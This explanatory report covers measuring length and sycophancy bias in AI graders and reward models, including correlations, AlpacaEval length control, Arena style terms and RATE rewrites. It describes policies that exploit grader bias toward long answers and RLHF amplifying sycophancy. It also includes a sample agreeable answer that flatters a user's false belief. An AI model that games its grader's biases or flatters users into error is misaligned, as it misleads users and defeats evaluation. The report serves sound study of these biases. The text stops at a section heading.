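# Detecting sycophancy and length bias in AI graders and reward models

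## How reward models and AI graders score answers, and when a score is biased

Language model developers need far more answers rated than people could rate themselves, so they use other models for much of the rating. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It learns to do this from a large set of choices between answers. An AI grader, or LLM judge, is a language model instructed to score an answer, compare two answers or check an answer against a list of criteria. In this report, "grader" refers to both kinds of model, and "policy" refers to the model whose answers they score.

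A score is useful only to the extent that it reflects the quality of the answer. Some graders give higher scores to answers that are longer, or that agree with and flatter the user, regardless of quality. This bias is hard to detect because longer answers are often better and users are often right.

Suppose a user writes, "I think water boils hotter up in the mountains, so pasta should need less time there. Is that right?" Three possible answers follow.

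| Name | Answer |
|---|---|
| Short answer | No. Water boils at a lower temperature there, about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, because the air pressure is lower, so pasta needs more time. |
| Padded answer | This comes down to how boiling works at altitude, so it is worth going through. No, water does not boil at a higher temperature in the mountains; it boils at a lower one. At 3,000 metres, for instance, it boils at about 90 °C. The reason is the air pressure, which is lower there. Because the water boils at a lower temperature, pasta needs more time, not less. In short, the water is cooler, and so the pasta needs more time. |
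| Agreeable answer | Yes, that's right, and it's a sharp observation. Water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, so pasta needs less time there. |

The padded answer is about three times as long as the short one but adds no information. The agreeable answer is wrong and about as long as the short one.

### Training a reward model on pairs

The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out step by step. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

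$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the short answer scores 1.5 and the agreeable answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator picks the short answer is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. Here that loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the short answer. If the annotator picked the agreeable one, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises that answer's score relative to the short one's. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into a single number.

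Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change how well they fit the label, so 101.5 and 100.5 would fit equally well. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

The other consequence is that the model reproduces whatever influenced the annotators' choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth, since an annotator may pick the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a wrong answer because it sounds confident. If annotators choose the padded answer over the short one 55 times in 100, the best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2 in favour of the padded answer. The loss does not distinguish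 this gap from one that arose because annotators noticed a mistake.

### Grading with a prompt

An AI grader needs no preference data of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the forms of grading that later work has mostly kept. In pairwise comparison, the grader reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and returns a number. Either form can include a reference solution, which helped considerably with mathematics at the time. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference.

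Comparing every pair of systems takes many gradings, because sixteen systems make 120 pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores require fewer gradings, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the grader. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise grading with collecting preferences, and single scores with uses that need an absolute judgement, such as feedback on a student's solution.

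The pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote also shows why it is hard to tell a grader to ignore length. They list depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, and a few lines later they tell the grader not to let length influence the verdict. A grader could hardly follow both instructions perfectly, because adding detail makes an answer longer.

Rubrics break the judgement into parts. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each prompt has its own list of criteria $c_j$, each worth 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, with weights $w_j$:

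$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Under Gunjal and colleagues' weighting scheme, the boiling question could have three criteria: the answer states that water boils at a lower temperature (essential, 1.0), concludes that pasta needs more time (important, 0.7), and suggests a remedy such as a pressure cooker (optional, 0.3). The short and padded answers both score 1.7/2.0, or 0.85, and the agreeable answer scores 0. Padding doesn't raise the score if the grader checks each criterion correctly. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall number from 1 to 10. This trained better policies than scoring each criterion separately, with a relative gain of up to 31% on a benchmark of clinical conversations over a 1–10 score with no rubric. But the grader again has to weigh the criteria itself, which leaves more room for a general impression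 to affect the score.

How graders score answers can change how models rank. *Prosa* (2026) had three AI graders rank 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the graders gave each answer one overall score, they agreed on the places of only 7 models and disagreed about which model came first. When they used rubrics, and some criteria had been filtered out, they agreed on all 16 places. This suggests that noise had little effect on the rubric-based ranking, but the three graders could still share a bias.

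### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. Rubric scores increasingly serve as the reward where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this development.

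In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. If the three answers about boiling water score 1.5 (short), 1.7 (padded) and 0.5 (agreeable), best-of-3 returns the padded answer. It would do the same if the padded answer led by 0.001, because only the order of the scores matters.

In rejection sampling, the developer also fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers. In Lambert's worked example, with five prompts and four answers to each, taking the five highest scores overall yields two answers to one prompt and none to another. Picking the best answer to each prompt seems safer, because the general level of a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt.

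AI graders also produce preference data, marking answers as preferred or rejected for other models to learn from. Lambert points out that graders such as GPT-4 have a known length bias and favour text resembling their own, and these biases can pass into the data.

Finally, developers and public leaderboards use scores to rank products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat characters in a production system, describes one reward model that scores answers one at a time and guides training, and another that compares answers in pairs. The developers use both to compute win rates between versions, partly to guard against a policy that has learned to exploit one of them. Public leaderboards use AI graders or, like Chatbot Arena, the votes of people who see two anonymous answers. El Filali and Bedar (2026) caution in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that voters may favour wordiness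 and assertiveness over accuracy, just as an automated ranking reflects its grader's biases.

### When a score is biased

A grader can be wrong without being biased. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates an answer's quality at the task from its irrelevant attributes, such as tone or wordiness, and from the grading context. A grader is biased if its verdict changes systematically when the attributes or the context change but the quality does not. It makes an error if it fails to estimate the quality. A grader that ranks the agreeable answer above the short one may lack knowledge of how altitude affects boiling, in which case it would make the same mistake even if the user had expressed no opinion.

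The definition is causal, and a correlation does not meet it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the difference in two formulas. Let $W$ be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it does not. The obvious measurement compares the average scores of answers with and without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

The effect of the feature is the average change in score when the same answer gains the feature and nothing else changes:

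$$\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the answers with and without the feature, called a counterfactual pair. The two quantities can differ greatly. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will appear to reward positive sentiment.

Length bias is particularly hard to identify because longer answers are often better. An answer about cooking pasta that also says how many more minutes the pasta needs, or recommends a pressure cooker, is longer and more useful than one that doesn't, so a higher score for it is not a grading error. Differences in quality can also hide a length bias. If the long answers in a dataset tend to ramble and contain mistakes, a grader that rewards length may show no correlation between length and score, because the penalty for low quality cancels the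 reward for length.

Length bias is a change in score that an answer's length causes while its correctness and content stay fixed. Zhou and colleagues define it as favouring longer answers, but it can also favour shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent reward models penalise wordy answers. Fein and colleagues ask that length make no difference to scores when correctness is fixed, and above all that it never push a wrong answer past a right one. They do not ask for indifference to length everywhere, which is sensible because readers dislike padding and many would endorse a small deduction for it. That dislike does not justify scoring an agreeable answer above a padded one just because the padded one is long.

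### The forms of sycophancy bias

A reward model or AI grader has a sycophancy bias when it scores an answer higher because the answer agrees with or flatters the user, whether or not the answer is right. This bias takes at least three forms, which need different tests.

Endorsing a false claim is the easiest form of sycophancy to identify, because the claim can be checked. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort a model's replies by whether they agree with the user and whether they are correct. Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who believes it is 6 is genuine agreement. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view, so that mistakes from ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy.

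Echoing an opinion has no answer key. On a contested political question an answer that takes the user's side may be as defensible as one that does not. What a tester can do is keep the answer and reverse the opinion in the prompt. If the same answer then loses points, the grader is responding to the match with the user. (The answer has to read naturally after both prompts, or the tester is measuring awkwardness.)

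Flattery is praise of the user, and it can accompany a correction as easily as an agreement. The short answer could open with "sharp question" and still be correct. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure excess praise by subtracting the praise a situation warrants from the praise in the reply. The warranted amount depends on the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability, so enthusiasm over simple arithmetic suits a five-year-old but not an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excess praise. GPT-5.4, prompted as a grader, was much worse at detecting it than their method. But what counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with each other and less with the researchers.

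Some evidence suggests that these forms also differ inside models. The 2025 experiments found separate directions in the models' internal activations for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and strengthening or weakening one left the others largely unchanged. The experiments studied models that write answers, so the result may not carry over to graders, but it is still a good reason to test a grader for flattery separately from agreement. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) adds that two models with quite different faults can have the same overall sycophancy score, and that some of what looks like sycophancy is ordinary politeness.

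The agreeable answer about boiling water combines a false claim, agreement and a compliment, so its score cannot show which of the three raised or lowered it.

Two related problems are also called sycophancy. One is a grader that changes its verdict under social pressure, for example when told that 90% of people think the agreeable answer is better, even though the question and answers haven't changed. Zhou and colleagues call this bandwagon bias and class it as a context effect. A grader could have this bias without rewarding answers that agree with users, or vice versa. The other problem is a sycophantic policy, a model that writes agreeable answers. Users notice this behaviour, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and a biased grader is one possible cause of it.

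### Why a small bias matters in training

A score gap of 0.2 has little effect on a single comparison, but optimisation can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known solution to the training problem, in which the ideal trained policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a policy pads half its answers, and padding adds 0.2 to the score of otherwise equal answers. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy pads 55% of the time, which is exactly how often annotators prefer the padded answer. At $\beta = 10$ it pads 88% of the time. Weak optimisation increases sycophancy if answers endorsing a user's false belief score higher on average than answers correcting it. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeable answers with very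 high scores can be enough, even if corrections score higher on average. If the original policy almost never endorses false beliefs, optimisation has very little to amplify.

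## Correlations in recorded scores and preference data

The cheapest way to look for a bias is to use existing scores, since this requires no new answers or gradings. A developer with thousands of graded answers can count the words in each one and correlate the counts with the scores. The same method works for agreement once someone has labelled how far each answer sides with the user. With preference data, the developer can check how often annotators preferred the longer or the more agreeable of two answers.

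### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The simplest version puts all the answers together, whatever prompt they respond to. This can give the wrong sign. Suppose a grader has scored two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 |
| A | 200 | 1.8 |
| B | 500 | 4.0 |
| B | 600 | 3.8 |

The pooled correlation between word count and score is 0.94, and the best-fit line rises by 0.46 points per 100 words. But for both prompts, the longer answer scored 0.2 points lower. The pooled correlation is positive because answers to prompt B were longer and scored higher than answers to prompt A. This may be because the policy is better at prompt B's subject.

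The within-prompt correlation removes such differences. For each answer, subtract the average length and the average score of all answers to the same prompt, then correlate what remains:

$$r_{\text{within}} = \text{Corr}\big(L_{x,i} - \bar L_x,\; S_{x,i} - \bar S_x\big)$$

Here $L_{x,i}$ and $S_{x,i}$ are the length and score of answer $i$ to prompt $x$. In the example the lengths become −50 and +50 for each prompt, the scores become +0.1 and −0.1, and the correlation is −1. (Two answers to one prompt can only give +1, −1 or nothing at all, so a real estimate needs many prompts.)

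A developer who used the pooled figure to correct for length would add to the grader's existing preference for short answers. Subtracting 0.46 points per 100 words would widen the short answer's lead from 0.2 to 0.66 on both prompts. This mistake is especially likely with reward models, because their scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which may account for part of the pooled correlation.

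Pooling also distorts estimates of a grader's accuracy. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and compared its scores with the dataset's reference score for each answer. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, a level many developers would accept, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so much of the agreement was about which prompts had drawn good answers in general.

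That kind of agreement doesn't help to choose an answer. Landesberg measures the value of a grader for best-of-N by its recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that it delivers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the grader's pick} - \text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random pick}}$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Coarse scoring was part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two-thirds of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

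Five other graders were tested on 500 prompts, and each had a higher pooled correlation than within-prompt correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.87 pooled and 0.70 within prompts for GPT-5.2 to 0.31 and 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B. An easy test set can widen the gap further. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's candidates, the pooled correlation for GPT-5 rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better at telling the original four answers apart. On a set of mathematics problems, where most of the variation in correctness was among answers to the same problem, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, as expected if differences between prompts inflate the pooled correlation.

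The reference scores are only a proxy for quality. Landesberg accepts that pooled agreement may be good enough for ranking whole systems, but it is the wrong measure for best-of-N. Landesberg also recalibrated the scores with length as an extra input. On average over the five graders, this raised the pooled correlation with the reference by 38%. But the recalibrated scores were 3.7 percentage points worse at identifying the better of two answers to the same prompt. Recovery still rose by 2.6 points, because length broke ties that would otherwise have been broken at random.

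### Regression control in AlpacaEval

Unlike a correlation, regression can estimate the effect of length alongside other influences on the verdict. The best-known example uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI grader compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The grader, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

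They first fit a logistic regression to the grader's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answer lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The first term is the general advantage of one model over the other. In the second, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences and $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a length lead of one standard deviation gives a value of 0.76, a lead of two gives 0.96, and further length adds almost nothing. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which affects some models more than others.

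Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together. They then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so that a new entry on the leaderboard leaves the existing results alone. To correct the win rate, they delete the length term and average what is left over the instructions:

$$\text{win rate}_{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

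In a hypothetical example, the model term is 0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The fitted probability of a win is $\sigma(0.2 + 0.61)$, or 69%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed the rankings. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model that used a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, and whose answers were more than a quarter longer than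 the baseline's, fell eight places. Proprietary models generally rose, while open models trained with human feedback fell the most. Dubois and colleagues suggest that some of those models had exploited the grader's bias toward longer answers.

The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over 38 models, up from 0.94 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). This is weaker support than it seems, because Arena voters also prefer longer answers. The match could have improved only because the uncorrected grader favored length more than the voters did.

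### Style terms in the Arena's ranking

The Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out the method in a post that LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the Arena, published in August of that year. The leaderboard already used the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength $\beta$ for each model in place of a score for each answer. Li and colleagues add a term for each feature of style:

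$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \lambda_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

The features $z_k$ are differences in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients $\lambda_k$ together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone. The length feature is the difference in length divided by the total length of the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) therefore gives a value of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

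When the fit included the style terms, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Length had a far larger coefficient than any of the formatting features.

AlpacaEval has a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas the Arena uses one for all of them. A single model can hardly shift a shared coefficient by writing in an odd way, but a shared coefficient can't account for one model's extra words being useful and another's being padding.

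Choosing which features to control for requires judging what counts as style. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to tone and announced that the new control would cover all categories of the leaderboard. Arena's *sentiment control* adds the number of emoji and a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. The scale might pick up some flattery, but it cannot distinguish praise of the user from cheerfulness about the subject. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard whose fit also controls for loading time, which can influence a vote even though it isn't part of the answer.

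Outsiders can now compute the style-controlled ranking themselves, since LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, includes a worked example. The Arena's rules still change. For example, its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that image comparisons made in agent mode count towards the image ranking from 26 October 2026. Anyone comparing a model's place on two dates should therefore check which votes and style terms went into each fit.

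### Fitting a curve instead of a line

A single correlation coefficient summarizes the relationship between length and score as a straight line, as if each extra word had the same effect. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of answer pairs in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They then trained a small second network, which takes only an answer's length $\ell$ as input and outputs a number $f(\ell)$, to maximize the correlation between $f(\ell)$ and the reward model's score. Apart from its scale, the function that maximizes this correlation is the average score at each length, so the network in effect fits a smooth curve to those averages.

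The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases sloped slightly downwards. A linear correction to such a reward model would subtract too little from the scores of short answers and too much from those of long ones.

In the last stage Zhao and colleagues train the reward model to fit the human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\big|$$

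Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $\rho$ is the correlation. Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps each, so that the curve tracks the reward model as it changes.

They also report a check that any developer with preference data can copy, which is to split the test pairs by which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Human choice was longer | Human choice was shorter | All pairs |
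|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The figures are the shares of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human choice. When people preferred the shorter answer, the standard Gemma model agreed with them less than half the time, which is not apparent from its overall accuracy of 66%. People chose the longer answer in 58% of the pairs, so a rule that always picks the longer one would score 58%.

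The corrected models also selected better answers in best-of-8. With the Qwen model, the win rate rose from 73.8% to 76.4% and the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%, while the average answer shrank from 148 tokens to 125. Two methods that assume a linear relationship scored lower on both measures. These results are reasonable evidence that the correction removed more padding than substance on this dataset.

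The curve itself is harder to interpret. It averages over all prompts, so it has the same weakness as the pooled correlation in the first example. The bend near 100 tokens may reflect how the reward model treats length, or it may only reflect differences between prompts with long answers and those with short ones. The answers are also short, so a curve fitted to them is weak evidence of how the model would score reports of several thousand words.

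### Agreement in preference pairs

Length can be measured by counting words, but measuring sycophancy requires judging whether an answer agrees with the user and whether it should. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader for both judgements in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The grader gives each of the user's claims one of seven validity labels: valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Combining the label and the rating gives a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement, meaning the answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

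They applied these labels to three sets of human choices: votes from Chatbot Arena, pairs from HH-RLHF, and the Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators in five countries chose among four answers. Each comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so general differences between prompts cannot produce the result.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
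|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 32,891 |

People therefore leaned towards the more agreeable answer, clearly in two datasets and barely in the third. But agreement is often right. For inappropriate agreement the gaps were only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story in which annotators teach models to flatter by generally preferring agreement. (Sharma and colleagues had earlier found, in a regression on HH-RLHF, that people tend to prefer answers matching their beliefs.)

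The preference looks weaker when measured over all pairs, because in most pairs both answers receive the same flag, and those pairs don't show whether people prefer inappropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, exactly one answer was flagged in 19.7% of pairs, and people preferred the flagged answer in 55% of those. In HH-RLHF, they preferred it in 58% of such pairs. A reward model given only the flags would learn to score flagged answers about 0.2 higher from the Chatbot Arena pairs and 0.3 higher from the HH-RLHF pairs. Strong optimisation can turn gaps of that size into large changes in behaviour, as the padding policy example showed.

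The preference for agreeable answers also varied widely by type of claim, which the overall averages don't show. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users rating answers to their own questions, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. People may plausibly prefer agreement more when the opinion is their own, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle that.

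These results all depend on labels from an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It matched the majority label of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade many of the same Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs. The three graders agreed with one another much less than the 92% would suggest. On the 14,201 pairs that all three graded, Gemini 3 Flash Preview flagged 42.1% of answers for inappropriate agreement, Claude 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.39 and 0.52 for the flag and between 0.29 and 0.41 for which answer in a pair was more agreeable.

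The main result kept its direction under all three graders, with preferred answers more agreeable by 8.6 to 10.2 points in Chatbot Arena and by 7.1 to 10.6 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, which was also regraded, the gap stayed between 1.5 and 3.4 points. Labelling errors unrelated to which answer people preferred will mostly shrink such a gap, so the real preference could be somewhat stronger. However, errors that all three graders share could widen the gap. If they all mistake a warm tone for agreement, for instance, part of the gap is a preference for warmth.

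Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested graders themselves, using new training runs. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy. For each value, they had a model write one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric's scores. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the emphasised rubrics and 36.9% under the opposing ones, and it was higher under the emphasised rubric for all 20 values. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The difference for the selected values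 is small, and they were chosen to produce it, but it is a causal effect of the rubric, which counting preference pairs could not establish.

### When length carries real information

If longer answers to the same prompt reliably score higher, the grader may be rewarding length. The scores could also be higher because the longer answers contain more correct material, because the better of two policies happens to write more, or because the user asked for detail. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. For this reason, they describe their analysis as observational and say that measuring the effect of length itself would require randomised trials.

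Correcting for length in such a case can destroy a good grader. Imagine one that gives a point for each correct fact and ignores everything else, and four answers to one prompt:

| Correct facts | Words | Score | Score after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 4 | 0 |

The within-prompt correlation between length and score is 1, although the grader has no length bias. A regression on length alone estimates an effect of 0.02 points per word. Subtracting this effect gives all four answers the same score, even though one contains four facts and another contains only one.

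Dubois and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they tried to game their own benchmark. They took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for mostly useless answers. But the short answers were also the bad ones, so the regression attributed their low quality to their length, and the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%. Penalising large length coefficients brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

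Adding a measure of quality to the regression helps only if length sometimes varies independently of quality. In the table, every fact takes exactly 50 words, so no regression could separate a reward for facts from a reward for words. Separating them would require some answers that give the same facts in more words, and recorded data may contain very few of those.

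## Controlled experiments on length

A tester can check for length bias by writing two answers to the same prompt that give the same facts at different lengths, then comparing their scores. The short and padded answers about boiling water are one such counterfactual pair. They make the same claims, so any gap between their scores comes from the extra words or from something else that changed with them.

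### Why one rewrite is not enough

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so testers usually ask a language model to lengthen or shorten existing answers. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only an answer's length, but it also changed other things, and nearly always corrected typos.

One of the paper's examples starts as a hurried forum post about the history of first-person shooters, with no capital letters. ArmoRM, a reward model, gave it 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version was also tidier, and scored 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the 0.038 gain probably came from the tidying rather than the length.

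RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues propose, therefore ignores the original's score and compares the two rewrites, since GPT-4o has tidied both. Let $y'_i$ be the first rewrite of answer $i$, which reverses its length, and $y''_i$ the second, which reverses it back. The estimated effect of length is the average over all $n$ answers of the longer rewrite's score minus the shorter one's:

$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = \begin{cases} R(x_i,y'_i) - R(x_i,y''_i) & \text{if the original was short} \\ R(x_i,y''_i) - R(x_i,y'_i) & \text{if the original was long} \end{cases}$$

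The correction can reverse the sign of the estimated length effect. A long post comparing baseball with cricket scored 0.140, its shortened version 0.133, and the version lengthened again 0.125. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length raises the score by 0.008, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it lowers the score by 0.007. Reber and colleagues report the scores of eight randomly chosen posts from this dataset. The average estimated effect across the eight is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight posts are far too few to measure ArmoRM's bias, but they show how large the error from a single rewrite can be.

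Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would attribute a 2-point loss to the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites shows no difference. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as the share of misspelled words rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

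The method gives an unbiased estimate if the side changes are equally likely whether the model is lengthening or shortening the answer, and if their effect on the score does not depend on the answer's length. Typo correction plausibly meets both conditions, but added information does not, because a model tends to add explanations when asked for a longer answer and drop them when asked for a shorter one. In another of the eight posts, the model added an explanation to each point in a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives. Rewriting twice cannot cancel a change like that, so for length RATE measures the combined effect of the extra words and whatever content came with them.

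Even so, the estimates for real reward models were much smaller than the simple difference between long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from relying on that simple comparison. They also tested a reward model that NCSOFT had designed to fix several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. They estimate that the fix achieved less than it appeared to, and that it may have made the model penalise complexity.

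### One correct answer at two lengths

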